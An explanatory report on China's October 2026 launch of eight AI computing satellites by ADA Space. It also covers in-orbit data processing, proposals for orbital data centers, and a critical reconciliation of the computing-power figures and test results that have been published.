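# China's October 2026 launch of eight AI computing satellites, and the plans to put data centers in orbit

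## Why anyone puts AI computers on satellites

A computing satellite carries processors that can run AI models in orbit. Most satellites have only enough computing power to steer, manage their batteries and send data to Earth, where people and larger machines analyze it. Companies and state laboratories in China and the United States have begun to launch satellites that do part of the analysis on board, and some have proposed whole data centers in orbit. Eight of a planned 2,800 computing satellites from ADA Space, a company in Chengdu, reached orbit on 14 October 2026.

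People give two separate reasons for putting AI computers on satellites. The first is that satellites collect more pictures and measurements than they can send to Earth. The second is that data centers on Earth struggle to get enough electricity, which sunlight in the right orbit could supply almost continuously. News reports often conflate the two, making a modest satellite that sorts its own photographs seem like an early part of a power-intensive data center, though it may not be.

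### Too little time over the antenna

According to *Trabant* (2025), a paper on sharing satellite computers among several customers, more than 1,200 Earth-observation satellites are in space, and 95 percent of them fly in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 kilometers. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet every one to two hours. It photographs the ground and stores the images until it is within sight of a ground station and can send them down. Operators like to build stations near the poles because a satellite in a near-polar orbit passes them on every lap.

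A satellite's contact with the ground lasts a few minutes, according to *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024). Its example is a six-minute pass at 100 megabits per second, which would carry about 4.5 gigabytes. A large imaging satellite can collect about 0.1 petabyte, or 100,000 gigabytes, a day, according to *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026), a report on the city of Hangzhou's website. To send all of it during one six-minute pass per orbit, the satellite would need a link of roughly 150 gigabits per second.

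Lasers come near that speed. *最近上天的卫星，为什么越来越“聪明”了？*, a post on the Chinese blog 反熵 (2026), describes a laser link from a Chinese Academy of Sciences satellite that ran at 120 gigabits per second and sent down about 1.6 terabytes in one session. Sending down 0.1 petabyte a day would take about sixty such sessions. Clouds also block the beam, so the satellite still needs its radio.

A satellite eventually discards the data it cannot send. Nearly 90 percent of satellite data never reaches the ground, according to Wang Jian, director of Zhejiang Lab, the state-backed institute in Hangzhou behind the planned Three-Body Computing Constellation of about 1,000 satellites. In China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026), he attributes this to limited processing on board. Chen, Song and Zhang (2026), in *抢占太空算力战略制高点*, also say about 90 percent, but they attribute it to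 the links, ground station coverage and short passes. Both explanations describe the same problem, because a satellite that cannot process its data has to send it raw.

Other estimates are lower. Fan and Deng (2026), in the Global Times article *在太空完成数据处理，“算力上天”让卫星更智能*, say that less than 5 percent of the data reaches the ground, and *Revisiting-Aware In-orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) cites 2 percent. The share must depend heavily on the camera and the antenna, so all of these figures are best treated as rough estimates for different satellites, but in every one of them most of the data is lost.

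Analyzing images on the ground also causes delays. Chen and colleagues point out that if the ground cannot receive an image, analyze it and send back an order within one pass, the next chance comes tens of minutes to hours later. Science and Technology Daily's *AI上天，卫星数据“地算”变“天算”* (2026) says that wildfire images analyzed on the ground often take days to reach the commander. The wait for an antenna can hardly explain a delay that long. Much of the time presumably goes on queues and processing after the data has landed, and faster work on the ground could save some of it without launching new satellites.

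### Analyzing the data where it is collected

In-orbit processing means analyzing in space the data that satellites collect. Chinese writers call this 天数天算 ("space data, computed in space"), as in People's Daily's *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026).

The simplest use for a computer on a satellite is to discard pictures of clouds. *OrbitChain* (2025) describes a research system called Kodan that reserves the downlink for cloud-free images. A harder task is to find something specific, such as a ship or a fire, and send down only its position and outline. *OrbitChain* also describes recent satellites that carry Raspberry Pi and Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers that need between a few watts and a few tens of watts.

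Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers this the strongest early use of computing in orbit. He argues in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that if software on board shrinks the data tenfold, the same link can carry the results of ten times as much observation. Whether the computer is worth its weight and power then depends on what it adds to the mission, and hardly at all on the price of a server on the ground.

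*Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing* objects that systems of this kind leave an incomplete record, because they keep only what they were programmed to look for. After a landslide, someone who wants last month's picture of the hillside may find that the satellite deleted it.

So some jobs may not belong in orbit. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) compares four places to run a job: the satellite's own computer, an orbital data center, a computer at the ground station and an ordinary data center on Earth. In one example, software that detects intrusions on a spacecraft must respond within 250 milliseconds. With the paper's made-up but plausible figures, the satellite's own computer takes 90 milliseconds and the orbital data center takes 180. The data center on Earth takes 320 and the ground station takes 600, so both miss the deadline. But the job costs $2.40 on the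 satellite and $0.40 in the data center on Earth, so without the deadline there would be little reason to run it in space.

### Inference, training and the units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Inference means running the trained model on something new, such as a photograph. Training takes far more computation than inference, and training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data.

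A satellite that detects fires needs only inference. Engineers can train its model on the ground and send it up by radio. Wang says in IT Home's *中国成功发射两颗AI卫星* (2026) that a model the lab finishes today can be in space tomorrow. Designers of orbital data centers mostly start with inference too. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) leaves out training because training needs huge datasets and very fast links. Turyshev is more open to long training runs if the data is already on board, since these runs exchange little data with the ground. The chips would still have to exchange data with each other.

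Chinese sources usually give computing power in P, short for peta, where 1 P is 10^15 operations per second. One TOPS is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, and one POPS is a quadrillion (10^15), or 1,000 TOPS. Both units usually refer to operations on whole numbers. One PFLOPS is also a quadrillion operations per second, but on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and a very wide range of sizes.

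These figures don't mean much without the precision, which is the number of bits each number takes up. For example, a chip might have 1,000 arithmetic units that each take in 512 bits per clock tick, with a billion ticks a second. If the numbers are 32 bits long, each unit takes in 16 of them per tick, and at one operation per number the chip does 16 trillion operations per second (16 TOPS). The same chip would do 64 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and 128 TOPS with 4-bit numbers, because more of them fit in 512 bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, but many trained models work nearly as well with their parameters rounded that far. Training usually needs more precision.

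If a launch announcement gives a figure in "P" without stating the precision, that figure can therefore differ by a factor of four or eight from one it seems to match. Figures within a single source can also be inconsistent. *China launched AI data processing directly in orbit*, a Ukrainian government page on the twelve Chinese satellites launched in May 2025, gives 744 TOPS for each satellite and 5 POPS for the group, but twelve times 744 TOPS is 8.9 POPS. Perhaps only the best-equipped satellites reach 744 TOPS, or the two figures measure different things.

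### Moving data centers into sunlight

An orbital data center would do computing work for users on Earth. The Chinese phrase for this is 地数天算, "ground data, computed in space." The argument for building one has nothing to do with satellite cameras.

The case for putting AI computers on satellites starts with the power grid, since a satellite needs no grid connection and no land. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and projections cited by Turyshev put their use at 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. People's Daily puts the figure for China's data centers at 196 terawatt-hours in 2025. Turyshev argues that builders are delayed by the difficulty of getting connected, which requires power lines, firm generating capacity in the right place and equipment with long delivery times, rather than by a shortage of energy itself. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference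 via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) also lists water, slow permits and opposition from environmental groups as obstacles.

A computing satellite needs sunlight for power, but in an ordinary low orbit at 550 kilometers it can spend up to 35.6 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, by Turyshev's figures, and must carry batteries for that time. Designers therefore favor the dawn-dusk orbit, which passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting. This orbit is roughly face-on to the Sun, so the satellite almost never enters the shadow. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) notes that independent proposals have converged on it.

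Most of orbit's advantage for solar power comes from having no night and no clouds. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, compared with around 1,000 on the ground at noon under a clear sky. Some advocates overstate this difference. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, says that about 95 percent of solar energy is lost by the time it reaches Earth, which cannot be right for a solar panel.

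Even so, Turyshev calculates that one megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square meters of solar panels, about four fifths of a football pitch. The satellite must also shed nearly all that power as heat. One megawatt is small for a data center. Meeting the growth in American data center demand between 2023 and 2028 would take 17,000 to 46,100 satellites of that size, not counting spares.

A satellite that filters its own images uses computing to save bandwidth, but an orbital data center has to receive every question and return every answer over its links to the ground. Turyshev calculates that a laser link advertised at 100 gigabits per second would average only 7 if the satellite can see a ground station 20 percent of the time, overheads leave 70 percent of the capacity, and the sky over the station is clear half the time (100 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5). Four stations with independent weather raise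 the average to about 13 gigabits per second. Eight add almost nothing more, because by then clouds are no longer the main limit.

A project's choice between the two aims depends partly on its country. *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026) contrasts SpaceX, which sees orbit as a way around limits on Earth, with Chinese projects meant to process data at the source. The contrast is loose, because Chinese officials and engineers quoted in People's Daily also cite energy, land, and the need to claim orbits and radio frequencies before others do. The Beijing Daily commentary *算力为什么要“上天”？* (Yuxin, 2026) calls the limits of computing on the ground the basic reason for moving to orbit, and cites the twelve satellites of May 2025 as China's progress. Those satellites mostly process data from space, however, and do nothing to relieve a power grid.

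### A fire, a robot and a chatbot

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *三体计算星座*, published in China Youth Daily, that satellites of the Three-Body constellation detected a fire in northwest China while taking routine pictures on 12 November 2025. Their software marked the burning points and the extent of the smoke. This is a simple example of why in-orbit processing can be useful, since the data is collected in space, the result is tiny, and getting it an hour sooner could matter. The article does not give the time the alert took to reach anyone, which is needed to show the benefit.

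ADA Space and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have tested controlling a robot with a model on a satellite. A person gave an instruction in ordinary language, the model worked out what to do, and the commands went down to the robot, which was on the ground, according to People's Daily. The case for orbit looks better for a robot on a ship, because there is no mobile network in mid-ocean. Chen and colleagues make this argument for oceans, deserts and the poles. But a robot that can reach a satellite can usually reach a data center on land through it, as users of satellite internet already do. Running the model in orbit saves the trip from the satellite to the ground and back, or removes the need for a ground station in range. That might be worth having if the satellite is already there to carry communications, a middle case that Turyshev treats separately and rather favorably. It is a weak reason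 to launch a satellite just to compute, especially if a small model would fit on the robot.

A chatbot's users and data are on Earth, so running one in orbit would compete directly with running it in a data center on the ground. Turyshev rules out interactive services that exchange a lot of data with the ground, but plain text would probably need little enough to be practical. With a 200-gigabit laser and four ground stations, a one-megawatt satellite could exchange 14.8 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing. If a reply takes a tenth of a watt-hour, that allows about 1.5 megabytes per reply, and a question and answer in text take only a few kilobytes. Video would be much harder to accommodate. The satellite would also need others to relay its traffic whenever no ground station was in view.

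Power is the harder problem. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026), Google's prototype for its Suncatcher project carries four of the company's AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar generation, and can run one chip for roughly 20 minutes at a time. The prototype has sent back text it generated, a haiku. The Chinese test satellite Chenguang-1, launched in late July 2026, carries a server with eight processor cards. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told Global Times that such a server could run common models like DeepSeek's and hold a fluent conversation. Cheng added that data centers on the ground have thousands or tens of thousands of cards.

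## The launch of 14 October 2026 and what the eight satellites carry

The private Chinese rocket company LandSpace launched ADA Space's eight satellites at 7:40 p.m. Beijing time on 14 October 2026. The rocket, a Zhuque-2E (serial number Y4), took off from LandSpace's pad in the Dongfeng commercial space zone, part of the Jiuquan launch center in northwest China. It also carried two laser test satellites from the company Lanta Intelligent. All ten spacecraft reached their planned orbit, according to 东方财富网's *朱雀二号一箭十星！国星宇航“星算”计划8颗卫星成功入轨* (2026), which reprints an article from the Shanghai outlet The Paper.

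Most of the information in that night's press coverage came from ADA Space's statement. Reporters got some details from LandSpace, and a supplier of the satellites' computers published an account the next morning. ADA Space announced the first results from orbit on 25 November.

### Ten spacecraft on one rocket

The Zhuque-2E has two stages and burns methane with liquid oxygen. It can lift six tons to low Earth orbit, or four tons to a 500-kilometer sun-synchronous orbit, according to 第一财经's *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星，搭载计算星座组网卫星* (2026). A sun-synchronous orbit, such as the dawn-dusk orbit ADA Space chose for its eight satellites, keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun all year.

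Satellites from customers who share a rocket differ in weight, shape and how they separate from it. Ma Haijing, who heads marketing at LandSpace, told 第一财经 that the company mounted them on the faces of a square column inside a nose fairing 4.2 meters wide. The column can also hold a stack of large flat satellites. LandSpace planned the satellites' positions and release order together so that they would not get in each other's way.

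Lanta is a LandSpace subsidiary, according to 东方财富网, so LandSpace was launching partly for its own subsidiary. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), a Global Times report, omits the connection. Lanta's two satellites, Guangchuan-03 and Guangchuan-04, are meant to test faster laser links, an onboard processor, a new type of solar panel, and a module that combines a laser terminal with a router. Their two predecessors, launched in November 2024, have reached 400 gigabits per second by laser.

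The Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, in *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天，太空计算时代真的来了* (2026), presents the Lanta pair as a test of the "highway" for a computing network in space. LandSpace describes the pair as tests for satellite networks in general, and none of the launch reports mentions a plan to connect them to ADA Space's satellites. ADA Space announced on 1 September, when its eight satellites left its factory in Taizhou, that it intended them to work with the twelve satellites of Group 01, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026).

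### Satellites named after a retailer and a talk show

ADA Space numbers its satellites in a series called Xingshidai, or "Star Era". This launch carried numbers 39 and 44 to 50. Each satellite also has a name, and several of these are company names.

| Satellite | Name | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Xingshidai-39 | 东太空 ("East Space") | ADA Space has not explained it |
| Xingshidai-44 | 东方天算 (Dongfang Tiansuan) | The Shanghai company that built six of the computing payloads |
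| Xingshidai-45 | 琏升国星一号 (Liansheng Guoxing-1) | Apparently the company Liansheng, joined with ADA Space's Chinese name |
| Xingshidai-46 | 名创优品yoyo (Miniso YOYO) | The retail chain Miniso and one of its toy characters |
| Xingshidai-47 | 《对话》 ("Dialogue") | A Chinese television talk show |
| Xingshidai-48 | 四川科技 ("Sichuan Science and Technology") | ADA Space's home province |
| Xingshidai-49 | 铂力特 (Bright Laser Technologies) | A maker of metal 3D printers |
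| Xingshidai-50 | 天铁科技-卫星隔振 ("Tiantie Technology: satellite vibration isolation") | A maker of vibration dampers |

The names look like sponsorship, though ADA Space has not published the terms. Some of the companies have other ties to ADA Space. Miniso's founder, Ye Guofu, bought 7.9 million of its shares before it went public. 凤凰网科技's *国星宇航启动港股招股* (2026) estimates that he paid about 160 million yuan. Tiantie signed an agreement with ADA Space in October 2025 for a "Tiantie computing satellite", according to Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025). The satellite's full name mentions vibration isolation, so it may be carrying a Tiantie damper.

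ADA Space includes Xingshidai-44 in Star Compute, but Dongfang Tiansuan describes it as the pilot satellite for its own constellation, Mingzhu ("Pearl"), announced in September 2026. The twelve satellites of Group 01 likewise count toward both Star Compute and Zhejiang Lab's Three-Body constellation. Adding up the satellites of China's various computing constellations therefore counts some spacecraft twice.

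### Computers, lasers, cameras and radiators

According to ADA Space, the group carries high-performance computers, low-light cameras, and laser terminals for links between satellites and to the ground. Deng describes the cameras more broadly as "Earth observation instruments". Low-light cameras suit a dawn-dusk orbit better than ordinary ones because the ground below is usually close to sunrise or sunset, when the light is poor and shadows are long.

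The satellites also carry two pieces of cooling equipment: a loop of pumped liquid that can move about 10 kilowatts of heat away from the processors, and a set of very large radiators that unfold in orbit. ADA Space planned to test this equipment, a laser network among the satellites, and the training of a large AI model in orbit.

News outlets omitted different items from this list. Both 东方财富网 and Deng include the training test, which Deng counts among the most significant experiments. 凤凰网's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026) leaves it out and concentrates on cooling and lasers. Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026) calls the eight "compute test satellites", a good description given how much of their equipment had not yet been proven in orbit.

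All these reports describe the equipment of the group as a whole and do not show which satellite carries what, or whether every satellite has a laser terminal. This missing detail matters most for the cooling, because a 10-kilowatt loop would be far too large for a satellite with a modest computer.

### Dongfang Tiansuan's six computers

ADA Space told reporters that it had developed all eight satellites itself. Dongfang Tiansuan said it built the computing payloads on six of them, in a statement published through 上海科技, *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026). Both statements can be true if ADA Space built the spacecraft and Dongfang Tiansuan supplied those payloads, but the launch-night reports could easily have led readers to think ADA Space had made everything.

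Each payload has a peak computing speed of about 2 PFLOPS and 16 terabytes of storage. Dongfang Tiansuan designed it to store AI models and run inference, and the statement does not mention training. The payload also monitors its own condition and recovers from faults, which is useful because radiation will sometimes disturb it and nobody can reach it.

A payload with 16 terabytes of storage could hold about 500 models with 32 billion parameters each, since one such model takes up about 32 gigabytes if each parameter is an 8-bit number. A large imaging satellite that collects 100,000 gigabytes a day would fill that storage in under four hours. The payload could serve such a satellite only if it analyzed the pictures quickly and then deleted most of them.

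Dongfang Tiansuan has not named its chips. It says it wants to test payloads with Chinese-made processors in orbit in the future, so it is unclear who made the processors in these six.

### How 2, 5, 10 and 50 fit together

Three days after the launch, 都市快报 reported that the eight satellites and the twelve of Group 01 have a combined computing power of 50 P, or 50 quadrillion operations per second. This was hard to reconcile with the other figures then available, which add up to 17 P. Dongfang Tiansuan's six payloads come to 12 PFLOPS (6 × 2), and the Ukrainian government page on the May 2025 launch gives 5 POPS for Group 01.

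Part of the gap might have come from a satellite design that ADA Space had unveiled a year earlier. On 13 October 2025, at a conference in Tai'an, the company presented Group 02 and a new satellite called Libra 10, which was to have more than 10 POPS. Taibo Network's report seems to be a machine translation, and its headline mistakenly credits the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. Eight Libra 10s would have more than 80 POPS even without Group 01, so the satellites cannot all be Libra 10s. If only the two without a Dongfang Tiansuan payload were Libra 10s, the total would be at least 37 POPS (12 + 5 + 20). It could reach 50 only if each Libra 10 had about 16.

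ADA Space's November press release, ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), offers a simpler answer. It gives a nominal computing power of 32 PFLOPS for one satellite in the new group, which the company calls Libra. Adding this to the earlier figures of 12 and 5 gives 49, and the release puts the total at "nearly 50 POPS".

No source gives this calculation, and the match could be a coincidence. If it is right, six satellites carry Dongfang Tiansuan's computers, a seventh is Libra, and the eighth adds almost nothing to the total, though it may carry a camera or a laser terminal. ADA Space has not said which of the eight named satellites is Libra.

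The sum also mixes units. ADA Space gives Libra's figure for FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Dongfang Tiansuan gives no precision for its 2 PFLOPS. If it meant 16-bit numbers, the same payloads might reach about 4 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and the total would be 61. The figure for Group 01 is also uncertain, and counting 744 TOPS for each of its twelve satellites would raise the total from 49 to about 53. So the total is "nearly 50" only with one particular choice of published figures.

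Jiemian's English-language article *China firm outlines plan for space-based computing network for AI agents* makes the units even harder to follow by defining one peta-operation as 10 quadrillion operations, ten times the correct figure.

If the sum is roughly right, Libra would have about two thirds of the constellation's computing power, 32 of the 49 P, and the other nineteen satellites would share 17. ADA Space describes Star Compute as the largest computing constellation in orbit, but losing Libra could cut its capacity to about a third.

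It is unclear whether Libra is a newer model than Libra 10 or uses similar hardware. In *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026), the Chinese news outlet Jiemian calls the satellite "Libra 32P", which suggests a newer model named, like Libra 10, for its computing power. But a chip that reaches 32 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers often reaches about 16 with 16-bit numbers, so the figure of "more than 10" PFLOPS from October 2025 could describe similar hardware at a higher precision.

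One large AI server on the ground can deliver about 32 PFLOPS. Nvidia quotes that FP8 figure for its DGX H100, an eight-chip server that draws up to about 10 kilowatts. At that efficiency, a 2 PFLOPS payload would need only about 600 watts, so ADA Space probably built the 10-kilowatt cooling loop for Libra alone, or for Libra and one other satellite at most.

### The first results from orbit

ADA Space's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 13 November, after an offering that raised HK$750 million, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Twelve days later the company announced test results for the new satellites, based on data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, according to 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026).

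According to the announcement, Libra trained Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter language model, and also ran it to answer requests, while the liquid cooling loop and radiators were working normally. Libra also trained a model without a break for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, roughly half an orbit, and the model's error fell steadily. The announcement does not name that model, so it may have been smaller than Qwen3-32B.

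These results are progress on the October statement, which only listed planned experiments. A computer in orbit ran long enough to change a model's parameters and improve it, and its cooling system survived the launch and unfolded. That answers part of the criticism from 凤凰网科技, which pointed out two weeks earlier that ADA Space's liquid cooling had reached orbit for testing only in October.

According to 智通财经, the cooling system "can meet" the needs of a 10-kilowatt computer running continuously. ADA Space has not published how much power Libra's computer drew during the tests, or its temperatures, so the cooling loop may have been tested only at a lower load, such as 3 kilowatts.

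The figure of 32 PFLOPS has a similar weakness. It is a nominal, or "paper", figure, although Jiemian writes that the tests help to separate paper computing power from the power really available in orbit. Even on the ground, training often achieves less than half of a chip's rated speed. To show Libra's actual speed, ADA Space would have to publish how much text the model processed in those 45 minutes, so that others could estimate the operations per second.

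CAICT's involvement makes the results more credible than the company's word alone would, but CAICT is not a disinterested judge. In April 2026 it helped organize a conference on the space computing industry where ADA Space announced an earlier set of CAICT test results, 凤凰网 reports. The company's announcement doesn't explain whether CAICT took its own measurements or checked data that ADA Space supplied. The release on ACN Newswire has a headline about a world record, but it gives CAICT's overall verdict as "initially feasible".

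ADA Space had called these the first batch of data, and the announcement has no results for the planned experiments with the laser links, the low-light cameras or Dongfang Tiansuan's six payloads. Until the lasers work, "nearly 50 POPS" is the combined capacity of separate computers, and no customer could use all of it for one job. ADA Space finished five satellites for Group 03 on 13 November, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026). That was thirty days after the launch, too soon for the tests in orbit to have influenced their design much.

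### Chips, weight, power, altitude and price

ADA Space's October statement, as the press reported it, did not name the processors or give the satellites' mass, electrical power, altitude or price. The November announcement added the 32 PFLOPS figure but none of these details. Some of them can be estimated from other figures.

The rocket could have carried at most four tons to an orbit at about 500 kilometers, and less to a higher one. That total includes the ten spacecraft and the column that held them, so the spacecraft would average less than 400 kilograms each. Libra may well be much heavier than the others, since it needs the large radiators and enough solar panels to power its computer. At Turyshev's ratio of 5,640 square meters per megawatt, 10 kilowatts of computing requires about 56 square meters of panels.

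The launch reports give the type of orbit but not the altitude. Jiemian puts the planned constellation of 2,800 satellites between 500 and 1,000 kilometers, but that range may not apply to these eight.

ADA Space has not published what it paid for any of the eight satellites or for the launch, so the closest available guide to their price is the company's order book. By 20 October it had orders for 114 AI satellites worth 3.48 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Adaspace Put AI on Satellites. Now It Wants to Sell Computing Time* (2026). That is an average of about 30.5 million yuan, or somewhat over 4 million dollars, per satellite. The average is probably a poor guide to the cost of Libra, which should be a good deal more expensive than the other satellites because it has sixteen times the computing power of a Dongfang Tiansuan payload and a cooling system to match.

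## The first twelve satellites and what they have shown since May 2025

The twelve satellites of Group 01 have been in orbit since May 2025, so they are a better guide to what computing satellites do there than the eight of Group 02, which arrived only in October 2026. Almost everything known about Group 01's work comes from ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, the two organizations behind it.

### The launch and the hardware

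A Long March 2D rocket took the twelve satellites from Jiuquan to a sun-synchronous orbit on 14 May 2025. During the launch, ten sat around a cylinder in two layers of five, and the other two were stacked on top, according to China in Space's *New AI Processing Satellites*. The rocket can carry 1,300 kilograms to this kind of orbit, according to the same site, so the satellites can hardly average much more than 100 kilograms each. China Daily reports that they fly at an altitude of about 500 kilometers.

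Zhejiang Lab began planning the constellation in 2023 and formally started the project in July 2024. The team had more than 200 people, most of whom had never worked on spacecraft, according to Sina's *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (2026), a report on a talk by the project's chief engineer, Li Chao. The team concentrated on the computing technology, and ADA Space built the satellites. The lab's policy is not to make or own satellites, according to Zhejiang Online's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026).

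The best-equipped satellites have 744 TOPS each, but all twelve together have only 5 POPS, which a mix of computers would explain. ADA Space has developed one AI payload with 248 TOPS and a later one with 744. Eight satellites with the older payload and four with the newer one would total 4,960 TOPS (8 × 248 + 4 × 744), or almost 5 POPS. Neither partner has published such a breakdown.

Nvidia also quotes 248 TOPS for the industrial version of its Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that draws up to 75 watts, so three of them would provide 744 TOPS. Another hint that the chips are Nvidia's comes from *In-Orbit GRB Identification Using LLM-based model for the CXPD CubeSat* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which prints the code for running its model on a satellite. The code uses a setting from CUDA, Nvidia's software for its processors. This evidence is only circumstantial, since some other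 chipmakers imitate CUDA. If the computer on each of the best satellites is three Orins, it draws at most about 225 watts, a small fraction of the 10 kilowatts that ADA Space designed its new cooling loop to handle.

In July 2026, *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* called the twelve satellites the world's largest space-computing constellation by capacity. That was plausible, but being the largest did not require much capacity. *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on running language models across satellites, reports that the American satellite Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025, carries one Nvidia H100. Nvidia rates that chip at up to about 4 POPS with 8-bit numbers, nearly as much as the whole constellation.

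### Two programs that share a first launch

The twelve satellites are the start of both the Three-Body constellation and Star Compute, but the two programs have different targets. The lab wants about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032, with a combined 1,000 POPS. That averages about one POPS per satellite, only a third more than the best of the first twelve. ADA Space plans 2,800 satellites by 2035, with more than a thousand times the lab's computing target.

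Early reports treated the two plans as one. OODA Loop's *China launches first of 2,800 satellites for AI space computing constellation* names ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab as joint leaders of a single project, and China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* describes both as working toward 2,800 satellites. China in Space's launch report names Alibaba Cloud, rather than Zhejiang Lab, as ADA Space's partner, probably because the lab's director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud.

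Translation has added to the confusion. The Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* gives the lab's target as 100 quintillion operations per second, which is a hundred times too high. The Chinese figure, 百亿亿, literally means "a hundred hundred-million hundred-millions", or one quintillion (1,000 POPS).

The two programs have since become more separate. Two more satellites joined the Three-Body constellation on 24 July 2026, and Zhejiang Online's *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026) does not list ADA Space among the partners. One satellite carries a processor from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX. The other runs weather models on its own measurements and sends the forecast to the ground. The lab can now count 14 satellites, and ADA Space can count 20 with the eight from October. Both totals include the first twelve, so there are 22 satellites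 in all.

### Stadiums under snow

Zhejiang Lab had put 10 AI models on the satellites by February 2026 and 20 by July. Li says the lab can install or update one within two days. The largest have 8 billion parameters, although he also says the hardware can support 140 billion. The lab has not announced running a model that large, which would take up 70 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

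One of the 8-billion-parameter models analyzes pictures of the ground. The Hangzhou government reports that in November 2025 the model surveyed 189 square kilometers of northwest China and identified stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow. The lab did not publish how many stadiums and bridges the model found or missed, how long it ran, or how much energy it used.

The most important missing figure is how long the model took to run. At one meter per pixel and three bytes per pixel, a picture of 189 square kilometers takes up about 570 megabytes, which a satellite could send down in 45 seconds at 100 megabits per second. So there was no need to process this picture in orbit. The need arises on a large imaging satellite that collects 0.1 petabyte a day, equal to about 176,000 such pictures, or one every half second. If the model takes ten minutes per picture, it could process only a tiny share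 of them.

The fire that the satellites spotted on 12 November may not have been a serious emergency. The model classified it as suspected straw burning, according to Zhejiang Online.

### A perfect score on gamma-ray bursts

Two of the twelve satellites carry X-ray detectors that can record gamma-ray bursts, which are short, very bright flashes from collapsing or colliding stars. Zhejiang Lab says a model in orbit now classifies the signals with 99 percent accuracy. This cuts the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds.

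Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Zhejiang Lab, built the model from MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open 8-billion-parameter model that handles pictures and text. They trained it further on the ground with 55,993 simulated bursts and 10,531 simulated background signals. Each example was a 20-bar chart showing how much X-ray energy of each kind the detector would receive in 300 seconds. They then rounded the model's parameters to 4 bits so it would fit on a satellite. They report that it made no mistakes on 15,756 simulated examples held back from training.

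The test was easy. The simulation included only bursts brighter than the average background, and the paper attributes the perfect score to how different the two kinds of signal were. A small conventional neural network scored 98.16 percent. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, that network has about 13,000 parameters. The large model is about 600,000 times bigger and scored less than two percentage points higher.

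The paper defends the large model on the grounds that it also estimates how a burst's brightness changes with energy, and does so more accurately than the small network (an average error of 0.118, against 0.18). The small network also gave physically implausible estimates for nearly every background signal. That problem seems easy to avoid, since a program could ignore the estimate whenever the network classifies a signal as background. But the researchers were partly trying to find out whether a large model could run on a satellite at all, and an easy task is enough to test that.

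All of those tests took place on the ground. The 99 percent accuracy that the lab announced three months later presumably comes from orbit, but the lab has not published how many real bursts it is based on or how many the model missed. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because bursts are rare. Astronomers detect roughly one a day across the whole sky, while the system makes a decision every 300 seconds, or 288 times a day. A model that labeled everything "background" would therefore be right more than 99 percent of the time.

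The data saving is modest in practice, since a satellite with a 100-megabit-per-second link could send 300 megabytes in 24 seconds. Speed is the better argument, because bursts fade and astronomers want to point other telescopes at them quickly. But the "seconds" seem to cover only the processing. In the paper's design, the detector finishes an observation period before sending its raw data to a computing platform over a link between satellites, and the result then has to reach the ground.

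### Why only six are linked

Zhejiang Lab had connected six of the twelve satellites by February 2026, nine months after the launch. On 6 February, according to Jiang and colleagues, three satellites worked together to collect data about the ground below, process it, pass it between satellites, run a model that identifies surface features, and send down the result. The model found the main bodies of water even though they had frozen over. According to the blog 反熵, this kind of work is supported by software that manages the processors, storage and links of several satellites together.

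The lab reported that every step worked. It did not publish the speed of the links, how long they stayed connected, or how long one satellite would have taken to do the job alone. Comparing that last figure with the time three satellites took would show whether sharing the work saved time. Sending a picture to another satellite takes time, so three satellites finish sooner than one only if they save more time on computing than they spend on sending.

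Nobody has explained publicly why the number was six. All twelve satellites carry a system for communicating with each other, according to Zhejiang Online, so missing equipment is not the reason. Some of the laser terminals may have failed, or may struggle to keep a narrow beam on a moving target. The satellites may not have drifted into suitable positions. Or the team may have wanted to get a small network working before adding to it.

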